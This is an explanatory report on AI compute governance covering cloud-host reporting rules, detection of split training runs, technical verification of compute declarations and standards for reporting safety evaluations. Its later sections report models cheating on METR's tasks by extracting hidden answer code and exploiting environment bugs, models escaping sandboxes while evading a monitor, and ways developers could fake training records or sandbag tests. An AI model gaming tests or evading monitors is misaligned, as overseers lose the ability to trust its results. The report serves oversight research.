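Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, placed its main reporting duty on developers. Those training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report the run to the Commerce Department, along with their security measures and safety test results. Owners of clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips, had to report the clusters' locations. Hosts were to report large training runs by foreign customers. Heim and colleagues point out that the order specified no way to verify what developers reported. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty.

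In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to put the hosts' part into effect. Hosts would have had to identify their foreign customers and make foreign resellers do the same. Mondaq's *Deadline To Comment On Proposed Rules Impacting Infrastructure As A Service Providers* (2024) lists the details hosts would have had to collect, including nationality, ultimate owners, means of payment and IP addresses. The rule mostly exempted Americans' accounts, so it could not have been used to check most American developers.

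The proposal would also have required hosts to report foreign customers' training runs if the resulting model could help with cyberattacks. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a host could not have escaped this duty by deliberately avoiding the facts. Reports would have been due within 15 days and would have given the compute used, the expected dates, and the security of the weights.

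*Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024) includes an analysis by Tim Fist, who co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*. Fist noted that the proposal's only technical threshold was "at least tens of billions of parameters". A host cannot see how many parameters a customer's model has. The reports would also have covered training practices, and Fist doubted that a French AI company would want an American host, often a direct competitor, to track what it was building.

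i2Coalition (2024), a hosting industry trade group, also complained to the department that the proposal lacked a coherent scope, gave too little guidance on what would count as compliance, and failed to account for how little some providers know about their customers.

The proposal does not appear to have become law. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a March 2025 copy of the text. There is no sign that BIS has finalised it since. The customer identification part also rested on an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, so the revocation did not remove its whole legal basis.

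More recent duties concern who uses the chips. Under a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China and Macau, BIS requires buyers to screen remote users. A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). BIS (2026) presents the broader rule as a way to stop companies from getting around export limits by renting chips in third countries.

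Exporters now need a licence if they know advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the limit to 758 H100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations.

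The exporter has to find out how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre won't or can't say, BIS presumes the exporter knew about a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the data centre's operator is also liable, and an operator already over the limit has 90 days to get a licence.

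The rule also covers customers from unrestricted countries that train models for restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A host has no record of whom a customer is training a model for, so it would have to ask the customer.

This duty to check customers would do little to test a compute declaration. The limit applies to the capacity customers can use, so a host can comply without estimating how much training they did. The duty does not cover data centres inside the US.

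The rule may also face a legal challenge. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority for all of the rule, since Congress has not passed a bill that would have granted it. As of early December 2026, no US rule known to be in force requires a host to report a customer's training run or check its records against a developer's declaration.

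### Detecting a run divided among several hosts

One host's records show only part of a run that a developer has divided among several hosts. Researchers call this "compute structuring" when the aim is to stay below a threshold, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid a report. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) sets out what hosts would need to record and share to detect it.

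Each host would record every large job's hardware, duration, energy use, and network traffic, both between machines and to the outside. It would verify the customer's identity and could ask what the job was for. Hosts would share key facts about large jobs with each other or with a central body, using customer identifiers instead of names. Each customer would need the same identifier at every host so that its jobs could be added up.

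Detection has two stages. The host first compares each job with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as potential training. If the customer declares that a job is training, the host accepts the declaration. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 total operations at this stage when the legal threshold is 10^26, so that the parts of a divided run are large enough for the host to notice.

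The second stage combines each customer's jobs across all hosts. It adds up jobs that follow one another, and jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data. An inspector takes a closer look if the total compute reaches the legal threshold, or if the combined speed would be enough to train a frontier model within three or four years, even when the total is still low.

The speed limit would produce many false alarms. Performing 10^26 operations in three years takes about 10^18 operations per second, roughly the combined peak speed of a thousand H100s. A company could easily rent that many just to serve a model. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections in order to miss fewer runs, but they assume that only a few companies would be involved, which looks doubtful with a limit this low.

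They also did not test the method on any host's records. It works only if the parts of a divided run exchange a noticeable amount of data. They recommend reviewing the limits regularly as training methods change.

Cloud hosts already record most of the information needed, but they share little of it. Egan and Heim warn that US competition law may restrict what rival hosts can tell each other about customers. They suggest the government publish guidance, as it did for companies sharing information about cyber threats. Hosts could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the entries two lists have in common without revealing the rest.

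### When the host is not independent

Checking a declaration against a host's records works best when the host has nothing to gain from a false declaration. But several leading developers, including Google, train in their own data centres, and others have close financial ties to their hosts. In 2024, Heim and colleagues cited OpenAI's ties with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024.

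A host that owns part of a developer profits if the developer releases a successful model early. It also risks losing a very large customer if it reports a problem. Heim and colleagues conclude that the host and developer have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". The host's invoices are still useful, because falsifying them would also mean falsifying its accounts. Collusion is a greater danger in the parts of the check that require judgement, such as deciding whether the unexplained hours were failed experiments.

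A developer with its own data centre may have no invoices for its chip-hours, and it produces both the declaration and the records behind it. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to these companies, so that nobody could avoid them by calling the computing internal. They also suggest a registry of chip sales, which would give regulators an outside count of the chips a company owns. That count would limit how much compute the company could have used, but for a big company the limit would be too high to help much in checking a declaration. In a year, 100,000 H100s at full speed could perform about 3 × 10^27 operations, 300 times the EU threshold.

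For these cases, Heim and colleagues propose whistleblower schemes, rules to keep hosts independent of their customers, and direct inspections by the regulator. Inspectors at such a data centre will still have to rely on the developer's own logs unless they can measure the computing independently, for example by tapping the network or rerunning part of the training.

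## Verifying compute use without relying on the developer's word

A developer with its own data centre could declare that 80 per cent of its computing serves customers and 20 per cent trains models, while using all of it for one large training run. Petrie and Aarne (2025) use this example in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* to show how ordinary bookkeeping can fail.

Much of the research on catching lies about compute use concerns treaties. Researchers typically imagine that the United States and China have agreed to limit AI training, and that neither trusts the other's companies or cloud hosts. A domestic regulator could use the same methods, probably in a less demanding form, since a company usually has fewer ways to cheat than a state. Researchers call whoever does the checking the verifier.

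### From a list of chips to a re-run

The developer starts by declaring every AI chip it owns and where each one is. Inspectors can count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin such inspections immediately if they had access to the buildings. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering messages from servers at known locations, because a distant chip takes longer to reply. This works only if nobody can extract the chip's secret key and use it to answer from somewhere else.

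The developer then keeps a register of what each chip did and when. For a training run, the supporting records include the code, the data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at intervals during training. Most of this is secret, so the developer sends the verifier only a hash of each record. If the developer sends the hashes before it knows which records the verifier will ask to check, it can't later swap in a different version. It can still hash a false record, though, and the verifier can't detect that from the hash alone.

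To find false records, the verifier picks some at random and asks for the originals. The developer loads them into a secure computer cluster, where the verifier compares them with the hashes and repeats the work. The developer has to trust this cluster not to leak its secrets, and the verifier has to trust its results. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted computing "a tall order".

Finally, the verifier adds up the chip-hours that the records account for. If the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run, the verifier can conclude that no such run took place on the declared chips.

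### Re-running pieces of a training run

The verifier loads one checkpoint, trains it on the declared data with the declared code, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If a run has 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, re-running the training between two consecutive checkpoints takes about a thousandth of the run's compute.

A matching re-run shows that the declared work produces the declared result, but not that the developer got the result that way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes "training" code that ignores the usual learning procedure and copies in finished weights hidden in the data. The re-run would match perfectly, so a developer could pass off the product of a huge run as the product of a small one.

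The developer could also declare work it never did, to account for chip-hours it used on something else. For example, it could claim to have run the same job more times than it did, or submit code full of pointless calculations that it skipped in the real run.

There are partial defences. The developer can prove that it started from random weights and took the data in a random order, which makes it much harder to construct data that leads to a chosen result. The verifier can test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it has just seen, as a model in training normally does. It can also look for abrupt jumps in the weights, which might show that the developer joined the records of two different runs. It should check every segment for these jumps, because only the segment at the join is false and a random sample would probably miss it.

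Baker and colleagues say that researchers have done only limited testing of these defences. Random ordering also doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its training data as it goes. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning is now a large part of training.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a way to check smaller pieces of a training run. The company doing the training divides the model's layers into blocks and commits to hashes of the values that pass between them. The checker can then re-run only a few layers for a few training steps. The scheme is meant for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model, but re-runs that need less compute would help any verifier.

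### How many pieces to check

Suppose that a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs n of them, chosen at random. Each choice has a 1 − f chance of landing on an honest segment, so the chance that all n are honest is (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of the segments are false, 300 checks catch at least one about 95 per cent of the time. The table's figures come from Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI.

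| Segments re-run | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

As a rule of thumb, a verifier needs about 3/f checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false record, where f is the fraction of segments with false records. The number of checks depends on this fraction rather than on the total number of segments. A hidden run of a given size affects a smaller fraction of the segments in a bigger data centre, so it takes more checks to detect. In a year, 100,000 chips averaging 4 × 10^14 operations per second perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, would be 0.8 per cent of that, and the verifier would need about 380 checks to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. With a million chips,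 it would need about 3,800.

The formula assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If 1 per cent of segments are false and half of those pass when re-run, 300 checks have only a 78 per cent chance of exposing at least one.

Hardware faults and software bugs can also cause false alarms. If they make one honest re-run in 1,000 fail, 300 checks will produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time. Cankaya worries that a cheat could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, and that a verifier who treated every bug as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. The two sides therefore need to agree in advance how to respond to a mismatch. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving on to focused investigations, more intrusive checks and temporary pauses.

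### When an honest re-run gives different numbers

Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A cluster may add them in a different order each time, and in training the small differences carry over into later steps. The hash of a re-run could therefore differ from the hash of the original even if the developer was honest. The verifier can still use the hash to confirm that it has the original record, but it needs another way to compare the results of the two runs.

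One option is to reproduce the rounding exactly. Cankaya argues that this is possible if the developer avoids operations whose order depends on chance and logs the type of chip, the exact weights, the software, how it divided the work among chips, and the number of inputs processed together. Cankaya's emulator does this for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but it only covers generating answers and is not optimised for speed.

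*OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the adjustments that training calculates for the weights, and accepts differences up to a limit found by experiment. It avoids exact replay on the grounds that this is difficult to deploy in training that developers have optimised for speed. The tolerance leaves some room for cheating, but this matters less for a compute declaration than for other claims, because leaving out a large part of a run will usually change far more than the last digits of the gradients.

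### Accounting for all the chips

Re-runs can confirm that declared work took place, but a regulator often needs to confirm a negative claim, such as "no run above 10^25 FLOP took place". No single record can show this. Compute accounting supports it by elimination: the verifier measures how long all the chips were active and subtracts the time needed for the confirmed work. The simplest version uses this formula:

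Chip-hours explained = confirmed operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Suppose power meters show 100,000 chips active for a year, or 876 million chip-hours. Each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations per second, and the developer has records for 1.2 × 10^27 operations. At 40 per cent utilisation, that work would take 833 million chip-hours. But if the developer secretly achieved 45 per cent, it needed only 741 million. The remaining 135 million would be enough for another run of 2.2 × 10^26 operations. The verifier could rule out a larger run, but not one at the EU's threshold or even California's higher threshold of 10^26.

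A careful verifier has to assume the highest utilisation the developer could plausibly have reached. Honest developers with inefficient code would then be unable to account for all their compute hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help these developers make their code more efficient, which would also lower their power bills.

Baker and colleagues describe two other ways to do the accounting. The verifier could estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use, but the energy needed per operation depends on factors such as the number format, the clock speed and the cooling. Or it could check whether each job's power use follows the pattern expected from the declared work, but a developer might be able to fake the pattern while using fewer chip-hours. They conclude that checks from outside the chip are best suited to rules that can tolerate a small share of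 undeclared computing.

There has been some progress on identifying what a chip is doing from the current it draws. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), researchers put a coil around a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training a model or answering requests. They fitted a detector only to the permitted activities, idling and answering requests, so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training, even when the researchers disguised the training in five ways.

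This kind of detector could help check a data centre that claims only to serve models. It wouldn't show whether a permitted training run had exceeded a threshold. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording the permitted work, the detector can also learn to treat training as normal and then fail without warning.

These methods cover only the chips the verifier knows about. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few factories make advanced chips, while a model can be trained across many scattered sites. They warn that even sites with about 5,000 chips might need monitoring.

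Another proposal would reduce the need for accounting by physically limiting the connections between chips. The verifier could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from users but not the much larger flow of data needed to train one model across many groups. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

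### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself:

- security features inside AI chips that log what the chips do
- network taps, which copy data travelling between machines
- power meters and other sensors, combined with re-runs
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- intelligence gathering by governments

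The argument for using so many layers is that a cheat would have to defeat all of them, and that they protect one another. For example, tampering with chips takes skilled people, any of whom might reveal it.

Security features inside the chips would give the most detailed view of compute use, but chipmakers often can't repair a flaw after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors are easier to replace, and their designers can put security ahead of speed.

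The verification layers that rely on people need little new technology. Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254 contributors and OpenAI's on GPT-4 lists 287, so many people could be in a position to blow the whistle on a large secret run. A developer might still limit knowledge of the run to a small, loyal group, and this becomes easier as AI takes over more of the work.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

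Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose attaching a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip or group of chips and sealing them together in a tamper-proof enclosure. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

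Such a device could count FLOP directly. In Petrie and Aarne's sketch, each guarantee processor keeps a separate FLOP count for each chip whose work could have influenced the data it holds. Whenever its chip sends data to another chip, the counts go with the data. Keeping the counts separate prevents double counting. If chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total on chip A could reach 5,000 instead of 3,000.

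At the end, the device signs a certificate that the model took less than a given amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure. Petrie and colleagues say the devices could also certify that nobody had ever trained a model above the threshold on a particular set of chips. This would be a more direct way to show that no such training had happened than inferring it from power meters.

The developer could try to evade the count by finishing one run, exporting the weights and bringing them back as "training data" for a new one. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would require either an auditor to vouch for outside data or a delay before the chips could use it. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 FLOP in ten stages would take about 30 months.

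The same hardware could block forbidden work as well as report it. This would make enforcement easier, but whoever controlled the rules could also shut down a rival's chips. Petrie and colleagues would leave blocking optional and suggest requiring several states to approve any rule change.

### MIRI's near-term system

Cankaya assumes that rival states won't be able to build a complex chip that both of them trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a backdoor by altering the chemical make-up of a chip's transistors, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya's design therefore requires both sides to trust only simple components that they can inspect, such as fibre splitters, which use fused strands of glass to copy a light signal from one cable into two.

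Network taps on the cables leading out of a group of machines hash all the traffic and send the hashes to the verifier. The developer keeps the original traffic and gets a copy of everything the taps send, and it recalculates the hashes to check that no secrets are leaving with them. Because the hashes come from the taps, the developer can't leave a job out of the record simply by not declaring it, as long as the job sends data past a tap.

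When the verifier picks a hash, the developer supplies the original traffic to an isolated room inside its own data centre. The room contains at least three small computer clusters: one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster re-runs the work, and the result leaves the room only if it is the same on all of them.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out a design for the taps, but not for the re-runs or the physical security of the buildings. Physical security is essential because a hidden radio or a signal sent through the power lines could bypass the taps. Cankaya thinks it is more realistic to limit such signals to below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them.

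The system suits serving models better than training them. A group of a few hundred chips can serve a model with little outside traffic, so taps at the group's boundary capture the questions and answers. Training may spread across a whole cluster, in which case the verifier would have to treat the entire cluster as one group or tap the much faster connections inside it. Baker and colleagues calculate that storing everything from one tap on such connections would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the tap would have to record only samples.

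### How soon the designs could be ready

| Design | What the parties must trust | What remains to be built | Readiness, according to its authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers (Baker and colleagues) | Depends on the layer: the chips' security, jointly vetted taps and sensors, or people's willingness to talk | Secure chip features, suitable taps and sensors, trusted clusters, tests for faked records | Whistleblower programmes and interviews soonest; no dates for the technical layers |
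| Hardware-enabled guarantees (Petrie and Aarne) | The guarantee processor, the enclosure and the supply chain for both | Both devices, and software to log and judge the work | 2–4 years if fitting them to existing systems is easy; 3.7–7.9 years if chipmakers must build them in and older chips must fall out of use |
| MIRI's system (Cankaya) | Its own computers, for each side; simple optical parts and physical security, for both | Hardened taps, the isolated room, mass-produced shielding | No date; the design should take weeks or months to deploy |

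Cankaya's "weeks or months" is a requirement for the finished design, not a forecast, and many of the parts still need development. Petrie and Aarne wanted their devices ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the major data centres planned for the second half of the decade. Their longer estimate counts from when a chipmaker starts work, so if one started at the end of 2026, the new chips would replace the old ones at the frontier between 2030 and 2034.

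In 2024, Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classes using trusted execution environments to verify AI workloads as needing research and development.

A lack of funding may be part of the reason. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for such devices in 2024, and another $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware mechanisms more generally.

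Some of the necessary hardware already exists. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype guarantee device that takes detailed power measurements. Companies sell network taps for other purposes, and the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to capture and timestamp its traffic. Researchers have also built a switch that removes hidden messages from network traffic, though Cankaya thinks a treaty would need a version with simpler, more secure hardware.

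Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs, could one day replace the isolated room. For a model with 13 billion parameters, one chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens. Cankaya calculates that ten chips could produce about 1,100 such proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.28 per cent of that day's requests broke the rules. These figures are for serving a model, not training one.

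None of the complete systems has been built. Nobody has shown that a tap with processors from parties that distrust each other can withstand a state's attacks, or built a tamper-proof enclosure that suits AI chips at scale. Baker and colleagues also say that nobody has solved the basic software problem of working out, from the data that chips exchange, whether a cluster ran only the code its owner declared.

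## Reporting safety evaluation results so that others can use them

Even a verified compute total doesn't show what a model can do or how it behaves. Regulators and customers learn this mostly from system cards and outside evaluators' reports. The scores in these documents depend on many choices by the people who ran the tests, and they are of little use to a reader who doesn't know those choices.

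### What a reader needs to know about a test

Readers need to know the exact version of the model and which safeguards were on during the test. A model with its safeguards on may refuse a question that it could answer. The refusal is useful evidence about the safeguards, but anyone who bypasses them will get the answer. Testers therefore have to switch the safeguards off to find out what the model can do.

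The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this for a hacking test it published in December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated company network in every completed run. AISI also disclosed that no person or AI was responding to alarms, that it had turned off one Windows protection, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A company that saw only the headline result would probably overestimate the danger to its own network. But AISI also noted that the models might have done better with a larger budget or a human helper.

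Models work on long tasks through a harness, software that gives them tools, tracks their progress and lets them retry failed steps. GPT-6 Astra used a proprietary harness to score 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. It scored 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's standard harness, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Both scores are accurate, but the higher one is better evidence of what the model can do, while the lower one is fairer for comparing it with other models.

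A success rate also means little unless readers know how many attempts an attacker could make. If a model completes a dangerous task 3 per cent of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) therefore recommends considering the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. It cites an AISI hacking test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the larger budget, so that score was a lower bound on the model's ability.

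The number of questions limits how precise a score can be. In the earlier example, a model gave useful answers to 3 of 100 questions about making a biological weapon. If the 100 are a random sample of what an attacker might ask, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 8.5 per cent. Even if the model had given no useful answers, the true rate could still be around 3 per cent.

How an evaluation scores refusals can matter more than any of this. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, because it assumed that the model was able to do the task but unwilling. AISI left refusals out when it tested whether models could escape from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without setting off a monitor. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in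 45 per cent of the attempts it did not refuse. The model refused in 64 per cent of all its runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, its success rate there would be 16 per cent with refusals counted as failures and 80 per cent with refusals counted as successes. Readers can convert between these figures if they know the refusal rate.

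The report should also include a comparison, usually the score of human experts on the same questions, and a list of the tests whose results the developer left out. Without that list, a reader can't know whether the published scores are typical.

### STREAM, AEF-1 and the EU Model Report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns most of these requirements into a checklist of 28 criteria. It covers benchmarks (sets of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method) that test chemical and biological abilities. Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a stricter version worth a full point. For example, a developer earns half a point for printing one sample question with an answer, and the full point for also stating whether the question is typical of the test. The developer may black out dangerous details.

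The developer has to put all the information in one document. If the benchmark's creators published human scores in their own paper, the developer gets no credit for them unless it repeats them in its own report. If some details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body such as AISI and print that body's statement about them.

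The most demanding criteria require developers to state which results would have led to a different conclusion. In one of the paper's example answers, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60 per cent, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has them, because the test is multiple choice and easier than real laboratory work.

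STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A developer could get full marks for a badly designed test, as long as it described the test well enough for readers to notice the flaws. None of the 28 criteria covers tests that the developer left out.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations, wrote a standard for the conditions evaluators work under, "AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations" (as cited in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions. Evaluators should at least be able to put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally examine its internal workings. They need enough time and computing power to explore, and control over what they test, how they test it and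 how they present the results. An evaluator could meet every STREAM criterion after two rushed days of testing, so a recipient needs to know the testing conditions as well as the information STREAM covers.

Adan and colleagues add that a list of participants doesn't show who was able to check the results. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, for example, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models itself.

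Developers can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report on each model with systemic risk. The report describes the model and its versions, the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It also contains all evaluation results relevant to those risks, and describes the tasks, the scoring, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and any comparison with humans. The developer must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, as well as any reports by independent external evaluators.

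This goes further than STREAM on two points. The developer must give the AI Office all relevant results, and random samples are harder to cherry-pick than a single example. But the developer largely decides what is relevant. Martino Lena objects that the Code lets developers define which decisions are worth disclosing and in how much detail. He proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make judgement calls, and developers would have to explain their choice at each one. The treatment of refusals would be a good candidate for the list.

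### How real system cards score

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three system cards from spring 2025. They chose the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed at the time.

For one test of laboratory protocols, the o3 card met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least in part. For a set of long questions about biological risk, it met 8 of 22. Anthropic's card met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's met at most 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues also combined the best reporting on each criterion from the three cards and found that 16 of 23 criteria were met at least in part, 8 of them in full, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. None of the cards included a sample question,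 a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of what would have disproved the conclusions.

The omissions changed what readers could learn. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and the comparison showed steady improvement. Reed and colleagues added human scores from other papers and found that the model beat experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. That is much more alarming than improvement over earlier models, although the experts had faced a harder format on one test.

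OpenAI's system card gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59 per cent, on a test of virology troubleshooting. The format used asked for one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran it in its recommended format, which requires finding all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but not that the easier format might hide an improvement.

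All three scorers helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that other people might judge some criteria differently. The scorers let the companies comment before finalizing the scores. The cards predate STREAM, so the results are a baseline and don't show whether the standard has changed reporting. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

### One set of runs, three time horizons

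METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can handle. It gives the model software tasks for which it knows roughly how long a skilled person takes, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 per cent. A time horizon of two hours therefore means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

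In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often cheated. METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

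| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given; too long for these tasks to measure reliably |

An invented example shows how the rule for counting cheating can have such a large effect. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds without cheating in four, fails in three and cheats in three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if the cheating attempts are excluded, and 70 per cent if they count as successes. The last two rates are above 50 per cent, so they put the time horizon beyond tasks of this length. How far beyond depends on results from the longest tasks, and METR had no data for several of those once the cheating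 attempts were excluded.

A regulator who received only the 11.3-hour figure would think the model can handle about a day and a half of work. The confidence interval would not have helped the regulator anticipate the other estimates. It ends at 40 hours, well below 71, because it covers chance variation in the tasks and runs but not the choice of scoring rule. A regulator who received only the 270-hour figure would think the model can handle nearly seven weeks of work and might well want to stop the release. The middle figure, 71 hours, is a less sensible compromise than it looks, because the upper end of its interval is more than five working years.

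None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task without cheating, which may be false if the shortcut was just easier. Counting it as success credits the model with skills it didn't show. Discarding the attempts distorts the result if the model cheats mostly on tasks that are hard for it. All three rules also depend on METR catching the cheating. In its own tests, AISI treats the number of detected attempts as a lower bound, since its monitor may miss some.

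METR didn't regard any of the estimates as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. Someone given only a single number would also have missed this, along with the cheating, which is arguably the more important safety finding.

The problem had grown since the earlier GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR's first estimate for that model was about 13 hours, which fell to about 6 after reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating. The choice of rule for counting such successes changed the result by a factor of about two for GPT-5.4 and more than twenty for GPT-5.6 Sol.

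### How an accurate report can still mislead

A company has reason to want a low score on a test for dangerous abilities, unlike on most product tests, so it gains from putting little effort into the test. It might use a basic harness, a small budget or a model that refuses most questions. OpenAI found, for example, that GPT-5.5 did better in long hacking tests when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model could keep track of it. A developer could leave this feature out and truthfully report the lower score.

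Selective publication has the same effect. If half of all runs of a test give a score above the danger threshold, a developer that runs it five times and publishes only the lowest score has a 97 per cent chance of publishing one below the threshold. McCaslin and colleagues mention companies that tested many variants of a model on ordinary benchmarks or compared their own models with rivals' outdated scores. They cite these as warnings of what could happen in safety reporting, not as examples of it happening there.

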